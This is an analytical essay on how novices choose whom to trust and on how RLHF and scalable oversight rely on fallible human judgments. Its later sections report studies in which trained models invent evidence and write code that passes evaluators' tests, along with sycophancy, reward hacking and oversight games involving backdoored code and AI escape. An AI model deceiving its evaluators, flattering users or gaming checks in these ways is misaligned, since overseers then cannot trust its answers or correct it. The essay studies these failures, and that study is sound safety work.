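Levy's main example is climate change. People who reject the consensus often admit it exists but call it groupthink. To answer them, a novice would need to know how much climate scientists should rely on one another. Some reliance is healthy, and biologists, for instance, accept evolution partly on trust. Both sides have impressive credentials, since the doubters' allies included Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. The doubters also accuse climate scientists of chasing grants.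 Even track records can be disputed. Years after the 2008 recession, experts still disagreed about whether it had raised or lowered the death rate, so Levy doubts novices can work out whether the advice to lock down during COVID was right.

Philosophers call it *epistemic trespassing* when experts settle questions outside their own fields, and consider the results unreliable. Levy argues that a novice who picks the winner of an expert dispute is doing the same thing with less training.

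Levy argues that people use credentials and consensus to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university, for example, comes to trust its professors. The average Fox News viewer and the average *New York Times* reader both accept an expert because a source they trust presents the person as one in a caption or spoken introduction, and neither checks the expert's record. They reason in the same way, so whether they end up with good experts depends on which sources they already trusted. If Levy is right, telling people to check credentials more carefully will do little for those who trust the wrong institutions.

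The objection is weaker outside long-running disputes. Levy himself remarks that when a track record is easy to read, people have usually read it already and stopped arguing. The disputes that last are therefore the hardest ones, and the failure of track records there is poor evidence about how well they help someone choose a mechanic.

Levy instead proposes changing the signals that novices rely on, so that reliable news sources reach more people and widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims. He compares this to the laws that governments passed, and the associations and exchanges that traders set up, when people began to buy from strangers and could no longer go by a seller's personal reputation. He admits that changing the signals would be hard without giving governments or companies a power that they would be tempted to abuse.

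### A test case: vaccines and autism

The American dispute over vaccines and autism is a hard test for both philosophers, because the usual authorities no longer agree. There is no evidence that vaccines cause autism. But *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered a reduction in childhood vaccines in August 2026 and publicly blamed the shots for a rise in autism. His health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has also linked the two. A parent with no medical training might hear from Kennedy that vaccines are linked to autism and from a pediatrician that they are not.

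The parent can't assess the studies, and a fluent speaker might beat a hesitant doctor, as Köhler did. Comparing the experts' interests doesn't settle the question either, because a critic of vaccines can honestly cite Goldman's figures against research that manufacturers paid for. Kennedy has the advantage in official standing, since his department includes the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) reported that the CDC changed its website in November 2025 to suggest that vaccines may cause autism. By Goldman's test for agreement, if officials rewrote the page to match Kennedy's views, it adds no evidence beyond his own word, because they would have rewritten it whether he was right or wrong. But the parent would have to learn how the change came about, probably from a news outlet that they would also need to trust.

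Kennedy's track record is easier to judge because a parent can understand it without knowing immunology. He promised to identify what was behind the rise in autism diagnoses, but Seitz and Armour report that after more than a year he had missed his deadline and produced no evidence against vaccines. This doesn't prove that vaccines are harmless, and Kennedy's supporters can say that research takes time, but it gives an undecided parent some reason to side with the pediatrician. Levy seems too pessimistic about such a parent.

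He does better at explaining why so many people remain unpersuaded. CIDRAP's *Almost 1 in 4 Americans believe misinformation about cause of autism* reports that in a survey of 30,288 US adults, 27% blamed childhood vaccines for autism, and people with a stronger Republican affiliation were more likely to believe in unsupported causes. We would expect this if people extend trust from politicians they already believe, though the survey can't show that this is the reason.

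The case is also awkward for Levy's alternative. The CDC's website was the kind of signal he wants, and NPR's *Pediatricians and health officials are sidestepping Trump's CDC on vaccine advice* (2026) describes a Massachusetts pediatrician who had always been able to send worried families there. Parents who kept trusting it after November 2025 got a worse answer, though they reasoned no worse than before. Those who assumed they would hear if expert opinion changed could easily have taken the new page as news of such a change. In *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, Levy himself cites the takeover of the health department as an example of why novices should not trust everyone with the marks of authority, and he concedes that they must "somehow" choose whom to defer to. Some pediatricians now send families to other authoritative websites, including their own. That makes it harder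 for one official to mislead everybody, but parents have to decide which website to believe.

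## What happens when AI models are trained on such judgments?

A parent worried about vaccines can ask who is speaking and whether that person has been right before. The raters who help train an AI model usually compare two answers from the same model, so credentials and track records can't help them choose. They have to check the answers or go by how they look, and training then makes the model write more answers like the ones they picked.

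### Correctness, approval and the training proxy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of reward. *Correctness* is what developers want, such as a program that works on every input, but checking it may take experts with unlimited time. *Human approval* is a person's judgment, usually made in a hurry. The *training proxy* is the automatic score, usually from the reward model, that stands in for human approval during training.

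Training optimizes only the proxy, so approval and correctness rise only where the proxy tracks them. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model raises its reward by exploiting errors in how developers measure that reward, without doing the task better.

Some reward hacking is easy to catch by reading a few outputs. Wen and colleagues mention a summarization model that scored high on ROUGE, an automatic measure, with summaries that people could barely read. But a reward model inherits some of its raters' mistakes, and if the model being trained exploits those mistakes, people who look at its outputs will approve of them. The developers may approve too, and conclude that the model has improved.

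### Choosing the best of a hundred outputs

An invented example shows how much a biased judge can lose. Suppose a judge scores each output by

score = quality + b × polish

where b is the weight the judge gives to polish. Quality and polish are independent, and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the judge picks the highest-scoring of N outputs, that output will on average have

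quality = m ÷ √(1 + b²) and polish = b × m ÷ √(1 + b²)

Here m is the average value of the largest of N random draws from the same bell curve, which is about 2.5 when N is 100. A judge who saw only quality would pick an output about 2.5 standard deviations better than average. With b = 2, the chosen output is only about 1.1 standard deviations above average in quality, but 2.2 above in polish. A judge who saw only quality could do as well by choosing from five outputs.

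Training on biased judgments can still improve a model, because the chosen output is better than average, so developers may overlook the bias. Even a weak preference for polish can do this much harm if polish varies more than quality does. For example, a judge who gives polish half the weight of quality gets the same 1.1 if polish varies four times as much. Length may vary more than quality, since a model can write a much longer answer more easily than a more accurate one.

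The outcome is worse when more polished outputs tend to be lower in quality, as when an honest answer needs awkward qualifications. If the correlation between polish and quality is ρ, the average quality of the chosen output becomes m × (1 + bρ) ÷ √(1 + b² + 2bρ). With b = 2 and ρ = −0.5, this is zero, so the judge's pick from 100 outputs is on average no better than a random one. At ρ = −0.7, the pick is about 0.7 standard deviations below average, and adding more outputs makes it worse.

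Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Picking the top-ranked of N outputs makes a trait more common if outputs with that trait are overrepresented at the top of the ranking. Idealized RLHF works in a similar way. It multiplies each output's probability by e^(β × score), where β measures how strongly training favors high scores, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. In the example with b = 2 and no correlation, this raises average quality by β and average polish by 2β.

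### Training against people in a hurry

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens with real evaluators. They used two small models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic coding problems from the APPS dataset. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, and each problem had 34 tests on average.

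The reading task used two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on this kind of question, and the other on votes from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so its reward was based on how evaluators worked. Evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so a program was rewarded if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This crude rule predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as another evaluator's verdict did, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63 respectively.

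The researchers then took 250 questions from each collection and showed evaluators the outputs from before and after training, without saying which was which. Thirty-five people hired online judged the reading outputs, with three minutes per judgment. Ten students judged the programming outputs, with ten minutes per judgment, and could run the program on their own tests. All evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

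| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialized reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any setting. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare one wrong output with another. With the specialized reward model, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance.

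Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people could not have caused the increase. Evaluators did not get lazy either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after training and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds instead of 540).

These evaluators had relevant experience but too little time. Many of those who judged the reading task were teachers, writers or editors, and the programmers had all used Python. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which most people could not read carefully in three minutes. An expert who can't look at the evidence has to judge by the argument alone, as a novice does. More time might have fixed the problem here, but it would not help someone who couldn't understand the passage.

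Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded the models for true correctness, using the answer key and the full set of tests. Correctness went up, while human approval rose only a little or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had with the proxy rewards. On the reading task, this training did not reward better explanations. The models' explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to answer that they were unsure. On the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence was better founded. The damage therefore came from the proxy rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

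### How wrong answers got past the evaluators

Evaluators wrote down their reasons, which showed the researchers what had persuaded them. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the untrained one often made up nonsense or quoted something irrelevant. The trained model once supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented quotations full of economic figures. The evaluator accepted the answer, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model also quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even an evaluator who went back to check.

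The untrained model often revealed its errors by arguing for one answer and then switching to the other. Training made its arguments more consistent, and the errors that remained were subtler, such as a false step from cause to effect in an otherwise orderly paragraph.

The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator tried, though it had never seen those tests. The untrained model's wrong programs usually failed the first one. In one pair, the evaluator accepted the trained model's program, which passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, and rejected the untrained model's, which passed 58.3%. The trained model also used fewer helper functions and more tangled loops. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on testing it, and the model had learned to pass their tests. Some evaluators also looked for lines that might crash on unusual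 inputs, and the trained model wrote fewer of those.

The model could have learned these tactics without planning to deceive anyone or knowing that it was misleading them, because training rewarded whatever got past a weak check. That may make the problem harder to detect. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. Probes of this kind had almost perfectly recognized flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage, but this one did little better than chance on Wen's model.

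### A challenge to the evidence

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious faults in the original paper's training code. The code cut each QuALITY story to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model, and didn't give the story to the reward model at all. When they checked the shortened stories with GPT-4o, it classified around 86% to 88% as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original training, the model answered "A" nearly every time or "B" nearly every time, and then defended its answer.

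A model that can't find out the right answer can only gain reward by arguing better. Chandna and colleagues therefore repeated the ChatbotArena setting with a newer model, giving the full story to both the model and the reward model and letting the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full story.

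The critics did not repeat the human study, and they corrected only one of the three settings. The original evaluators still accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, but the critique undermines the claim that ordinary, competent RLHF produces such answers on the reading task. Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They wrote that common training software also cuts texts, and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because real raters can't check a long article in a few minutes. That describes many raters fairly, but a developer who wants correct answers would at least let the model read the story.

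The programming result seems more reliable. The code cut about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if that explained most of the effect. However, the reward came from two easy tests that imitated human judges, and the models were small by 2024 standards. Wen and colleagues showed how training can teach a model to get past human checks, but their percentages don't reliably indicate how often this happens in commercial models.

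### What raters reward besides being right

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in 2023 that people approve flawed answers that sound assertive, according to Wen and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues reported the same year that people are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

Length is another bias, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects much of the evidence for it. Raters choose longer answers disproportionately often, and rankings of AI models change substantially when researchers control for length. The imbalance can be small. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, preferred answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. Most pairs are close in length, and neither length nor politeness does much to predict which answer won.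 But *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that RLHF dramatically amplifies a slight skew of this kind. Training can keep adding sentences for as long as the score rises, beyond the small differences in length that raters saw.

Some developers replace raters' overall impressions with a checklist of criteria, but this doesn't necessarily help, because checklists can also favor longer answers. In a 2026 study that *Reward Bias Substitution* cites, criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers satisfied more of them. Criteria that reward leaving something out showed no such link with length, but they carried little weight.

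Developers can subtract points for length, but a reward model usually relies on several such cues at once. If it also favors agreement, the model being trained can still raise its score by agreeing more. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias often redirects training toward another, and that reward models typically meet the conditions for this.

Not all of these biases come directly from raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people's preferences with those of four reward models and found the largest mismatches for vagueness and jargon, which the models favored much more strongly than people did. The models favored agreeable answers about as strongly as people did. Better raters might therefore reduce flattery more than jargon, because some of the jargon bias appears only when the reward model generalizes from raters' choices.

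### When training favors agreement

Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model affirms a user's false belief. To measure how much current rewards encourage this, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

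Picking the best-scored answer from a larger set made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others. So the same reward model can push a system toward the truth on most questions and away from it on a large minority. Shapira and colleagues also point out that training has little to amplify when a model almost never agrees with a particular mistake.

The effect of training depends on more than which answers most raters prefer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters compare one correction with each of ten agreeing answers. They prefer each of the first nine to the correction 60% of the time, but they prefer the tenth, a very bad answer, only 1% of the time. If the correction has a score of 0, the usual reward-model formula gives the nine answers about 0.4 each and the tenth about −4.6. The average score for agreeing answers is slightly below zero, so very light training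 would slightly reduce agreement. Harder training would increase agreement because it concentrates on the highest-scoring answers, all of which agree.

This has happened outside the laboratory too. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI attributed a decline in a model's behavior to giving too much weight to short-term preferences. Chandna and colleagues accept that deployed systems have learned to mislead people, but they attribute this to training on feedback from users, which they think differs in important ways from the judgments of hired raters. The difference may matter because users judge answers to their own questions. A user with a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that repeats it, while a hired rater may not share the belief. Shapira and colleagues predict that training produces more sycophancy when the same person writes the question and rates the answers,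 but they haven't tested this.

They also work out that the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy is to subtract points when a response agrees with a user's false belief. Earlier work found that penalizing agreement reduces sycophancy. But to apply this penalty, developers have to know which beliefs are false, and they wouldn't know this on questions that nobody can check. They also need a program that can recognize agreement even when a model expresses it through tone or selective emphasis.

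### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A rater without an answer key may also prefer a specific, confident reply to "I don't know". The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, the "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

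so it covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave figures for October, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) added two models in November.

| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% |
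| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

A model with a high rate can still answer most questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, answers 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its overall score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it gets about 12% wrong, which is more than half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% correctly but gets about 5% wrong. Someone who can't check the answers would learn more from Fable but would also pick up more false beliefs.

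Models have improved on this measure, though unevenly. When Artificial Analysis introduced the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). In September 2026, the firm found that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% on the earlier version of the test, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The rate rose again to 59% with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

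We can't tell from these figures how much of the guessing comes from human raters. Training a model on questions with an answer key also teaches it to guess if declining to answer earns no credit, since a guess is sometimes right. Google's low rates suggest that a capable model can be trained without making it guess heavily. But a model can also get a low rate by declining often. A tiny model called LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8% despite its limited knowledge.

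## How can a hard judgment be built from easier ones?

Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a passage that most people could not read in that time. The same evaluators could have checked a claim about a single paragraph. In several proposals for scalable oversight, people therefore split a judgment they can't make reliably into smaller ones they can, and AI models do most of the work.

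Suppose a city official has to name the largest risks of building a proposed tram line, based on a hundred-page engineering report. The official is not an engineer and has no time to read the whole report. An AI model could read it and list the risks in seconds, but the official could judge the list only by how sensible it looks.

### Amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed *amplification*, in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones that AI assistants answer. For the tram report, one round would go like this:

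1. The official thinks of a smaller question that would help, such as whether the cost estimates match those of similar lines. A copy of the current model answers it.
2. After reading the answer, the official asks another question, perhaps about the ground survey, and another copy answers. This continues for a set number of questions.
3. The official combines the answers into one answer about the largest risks.
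4. Developers train the model to give that combined answer directly when it receives the original question.

The next round starts with the improved model, which can handle harder subquestions. At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only what the person can answer alone. Once it has learned those answers, a person working with several copies can do slightly better, and the model learns from that. The improvement in each round can be small. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn.

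The official has to know which questions matter and what follows from the answers, but does not have to check every answer, because earlier rounds are supposed to have made the model reliable on questions of that size. A person can answer the smallest questions, such as how deep the groundwater is under the main station, alone by looking at a page or two.

No outside standard defines a good answer. The model picks up the official's way of weighing cost against delay, along with the official's blind spots. If the official never asks about flooding, the model learns to leave it off the list.

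If all goes well, the final model behaves roughly like an enormous team of people who each handle one small piece. But it answers in one go, and may reach its answers quite differently from the way the official did. Someone who later gets a list of risks from it has no chain of small steps to check, so they have to base their trust on how developers trained the model.

Christiano and colleagues tested the training process on five algorithmic tasks, including finding the shortest path through a network. In another task, the model sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and must say where an item ends up after many shuffles. To find its position after 20 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 10, then where an item starting from there would be after another 10. Repeated halving eventually reduces the question to a single shuffle, which the rule answers directly.

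The model trained with amplification learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. The comparison model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split questions and combine answers, because a second model learned to imitate those demonstrations and produced the rest.

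However, no person took part in the experiments. A hand-written program split up the tasks, and every basic fact it looked up was correct. The experiments therefore show that this kind of training can work when the splitting is good, but, as the researchers acknowledge, they don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

### Recursive reward modelling

In those experiments, the model learned to copy combined answers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed *recursive reward modelling*, in which AI assistants trained on easier tasks help people evaluate a more capable system's work on a harder one. People's verdicts then train a reward model, as in ordinary RLHF.

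Suppose developers want a model that writes engineering reports. They first train assistants for narrower jobs, such as summarizing a chapter, checking the arithmetic or comparing costs with those of earlier projects. People can judge this work without help. The official then uses the assistants to decide which of two tram reports is better, and the report-writing model learns from such decisions. Once trained, it can help people evaluate something harder, such as a transport plan for the whole region.

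Leike and colleagues describe their method as a form of amplification that uses reward modelling in place of imitation. This means the official only has to recognize a good answer, with help, rather than produce one. The method therefore depends on evaluation being easier than production, the asymmetry Wei describes. Leike and colleagues concede that evaluation isn't easier for yes-or-no questions, but argue that it is if the user also wants an explanation, because explanations are usually easier to evaluate than to produce. That is too optimistic for novices, because the model's arguments for its answers misled Wen's evaluators, who had read them.

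The assistants also have to cover everything that matters. If none of them looks at flood protection, the report-writing model can neglect it without losing reward. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI system propose how to divide the evaluation and another point out what the proposal omits. They leave open whether a weaker assistant's mistakes grow in the next system or training can reduce them.

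### A test on whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, ran the main early test of decomposition with people. They trained versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to summarize novels. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarized each one. The model then summarized those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated the process until one summary covered the book.

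The researchers trained the model on summaries that people wrote and on people's comparisons of pairs of the model's summaries. People took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarize it, which was over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks took. The researchers could therefore collect far more judgments on the smaller tasks for the same human effort.

The test used 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of the model's summaries were better. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15% got a 5, ratings that human summaries sometimes received too. But on average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones.

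Many of the summaries read like lists of events. The model often confused characters, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out his presidency. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. The model was given only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage".

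Even good summaries of each small part can leave out information that matters to the whole. A clue in a mystery may look too minor to keep until the ending shows why it mattered. In the tram report, a soil measurement in an appendix could seem harmless until one reads the tunnel design 60 pages later.

Errors also accumulated from one level to the next. Ratings for whole-book summaries were significantly lower than for any of the smaller tasks. During training, people compared a summary only with the text the model had received, which at the higher levels consisted of its own earlier summaries, so they could approve a summary that faithfully repeated an earlier mistake. They also agreed with each other less when those earlier summaries were less coherent. Training on the higher levels did not improve the results. The last large model trained that way was noticeably worse than the one before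 it, and Wu and colleagues could not determine why.

A technical report may be easier to split than a novel. Only six of the 40 books were nonfiction, but their summaries ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th by average rating. But the people who judged the summaries lacked time rather than knowledge. They could understand any passage they read, whereas the official may not understand a page on soil mechanics.

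### What decomposition costs

Suppose the official splits the question about risks into five, splits each of those into five, and continues for four levels. That produces 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 questions at the bottom, plus 156 above them that someone must answer by combining the answers below. At ten minutes each, the work would take about 130 hours, much longer than reading the report. Amplification avoids this by training the model after each round. The official then asks only the top five questions, and the model answers each one directly.

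Training doesn't remove the problem of errors. If n answers must all be right, and each is right with probability p independently of the others, then

chance that the whole is right = pⁿ

If each answer is right 99% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is about 37% for 100 answers and about 0.2% for 625. To be 90% sure that all 625 are right, the official would need answers that are wrong at most about once in 5,900 times.

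Few real questions depend so heavily on every answer being right. A wrong answer about the design of a tram stop probably wouldn't change the list of largest risks. The official can also ask three copies of the model each question and take the majority answer. If the copies' errors are independent, this cuts the error rate from 1% to about 0.03% and raises the chance that all 100 answers are right to 97%.

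But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so asking three of them can be like asking three followers of Goldman's guru. Shared mistakes make the 37% figure too pessimistic, because clustered errors leave more reports free of error. They also make the remaining failures harder to notice, because many branches then support the same wrong conclusion.

Debate is meant to save most of this work. Two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, who examines only the branch they dispute.

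### When the parts stay hard

Some judgments may not split into parts that a novice can judge. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *crisp* tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from *fuzzy* ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. The paper is about AI agents that would do safety research and assess whether the next AI system is safe. That work would include fuzzy tasks, such as deciding how relevant an experiment on one model is to the behavior of another.

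The tram report's passenger forecast may rely on another city's experience, and transport experts may disagree about whether the two cities are alike enough. The official can ask about their size, density and car ownership separately, but still has to decide how much each difference matters. Existing methods assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. Bowkis and colleagues expect that assumption to fail for some parts of hard research tasks.

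They reply that decomposition remains useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. Whether that is true of safety research is an open question. By the arithmetic above, being easier may not be enough. Suppose the official would judge the whole report correctly 70% of the time, and each of five parts 90% of the time. If the conclusion needs all five judgments to be right and errors are independent, splitting the question lowers the official's accuracy to 59%. Matching the original 70% would require judging each part correctly about 93% of the time. If the conclusion can still be right despite a mistake or two, the judgments of the parts can be less reliable.

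Combining the parts can also go wrong even when every part is sound. The tram report's forecasts of passengers, ticket revenue and road traffic may all depend on one estimate of population growth. An official who counts them as three independent reasons to build the line will be too confident. Bowkis and colleagues consider this a serious gap in current methods, because ten safety studies that share a mistaken assumption can look like overwhelming evidence.

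An early experiment by the research organization Ought (2020) tested how well people judge one step of an argument without seeing the rest. An expert read a whole movie review, made a true or false claim about it, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against each step. A claim passed only if judges found every step likely to be valid.

Across 49 such arguments, accuracy was 55% when judges saw only the claim, 65% when they also saw quotations, and 69% with the full argument. The experimenters chose the scoring rules after seeing the data, and the full-argument figure fell to 55% under a different rule. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

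The false positives show how combining easier judgments can fail. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting points were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges accepted the claim because they didn't notice that a piece of evidence was missing.

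*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test, which used the questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was initially least confident. The model split each question into parts and answered them, and people supplied their own answers to the parts on which it was less than 80% confident. The model then combined everything into a final answer.

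| Kind of question | Gain in people's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reading long passages (QuALITY) | 25 points |
| Very difficult exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 18 points |
| Factual questions that need a search (FACTS Search) | 10 points |
| Detecting deception (three datasets) | 0 points |

The samples were small, with at most about 15 of the exam questions, and some of the gain may come from the model, since it did the splitting and combining. The most informative result is the zero, which Xu and colleagues suggest arose because the model broke down what a conversation was about instead of the question of whether the AI in it was being deceptive. People could then answer every part correctly without learning whether the AI was deceptive. Leike's team warned about this omission, and a novice who relies on an AI model to do the splitting may be unable to notice it.

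### Chains of overseers

Recursive reward modelling forms a chain in which each trusted system helps people oversee a stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such chains would succeed. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent that tries to get past it, and gave both players Elo ratings, as in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

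1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

so an overseer wins half the time against an equally rated opponent and about 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind. Every step in the chain has to succeed, so the chances multiply.

More steps can help, but only if the task favors the overseer. Suppose the target system is 800 points stronger than the first overseer, and the task gives overseers a 600-point advantage over opponents of equal ability. With a single step, the overseer is 200 points behind and succeeds 24% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each overseer is 400 points ahead and succeeds 91% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 68% of the time. Without the 600-point advantage, one step would succeed about 1% of the time and four steps 0.3%.

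Engels and colleagues had language models play four such games. Using the best number of steps for each game, they then estimated the success rate for a target 400 points stronger than the first overseer.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
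| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge who guesses would be right 50% of the time. The estimates generally fall further as the gap widens.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. The weakest and strongest models in the experiments were only 274 points apart, so the figures for a 400-point gap extrapolate beyond the data. The ratings of general ability came from ChatbotArena, where users' votes partly reflect style. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, which is far behind current systems, and the models misbehaved because the researchers told them to. Stronger models did better at the code game because more of their hidden flaws worked. A working flaw from a strong model was no more likely to fool the overseer than one from a weak model,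 which is mildly encouraging.

The researchers also tested only single steps, then used those results to calculate how chains would perform. In a real chain, an early failure would probably make later ones more likely, because people who wrongly approve one system will rely on its help when they judge the next.

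## Do people judge better with an AI assistant?

The official with the tram report could also skip the careful splitting and discuss the report with an AI assistant. Testing whether that improves people's judgment is awkward, because experimenters can't score the judges on work that nobody can check. In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called *sandwiching*. Experimenters choose a task on which a model has more knowledge than ordinary people but less than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or their writing. The experts only mark the result at the end.

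The non-experts are in the position everyone may be in with more capable models, except that someone can still tell them when they have failed. Researchers can use those failures to improve the method until non-experts get new tasks right at the first attempt. Bowman and colleagues think a method this reliable would probably carry over, at least in some important ways, to models that know more than any expert. It might still fail if those models made new kinds of mistakes.

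### A promising first test

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022, with an answer key in place of the experts. People chatted with a language model while answering four-option multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level, and others from QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen's team also used. The QuALITY questions were about stories of some 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes.

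| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and only four people's results counted for each task. The researchers hired five people per task but dropped one from each group for doing better alone than the model did. That fits the design, since sandwiching needs people who know less than the model, but it also makes it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help. Participants learned the right answer after each question, which no real overseer could, though their accuracy hardly improved as they went along.

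The participants picked up some sensible habits. On the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and then searched the text for it. On the exam questions, they asked about each option separately, resetting the conversation in between, and checked whether the answers contradicted each other. But they also became overconfident. On the MMLU questions where the group's combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, only 81% of the answers were right.

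### Would deferring have worked as well?

Researchers later reanalyzed these conversations in *Confirmation bias*. On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best when they sent none. The researchers suspect that participants often answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest.

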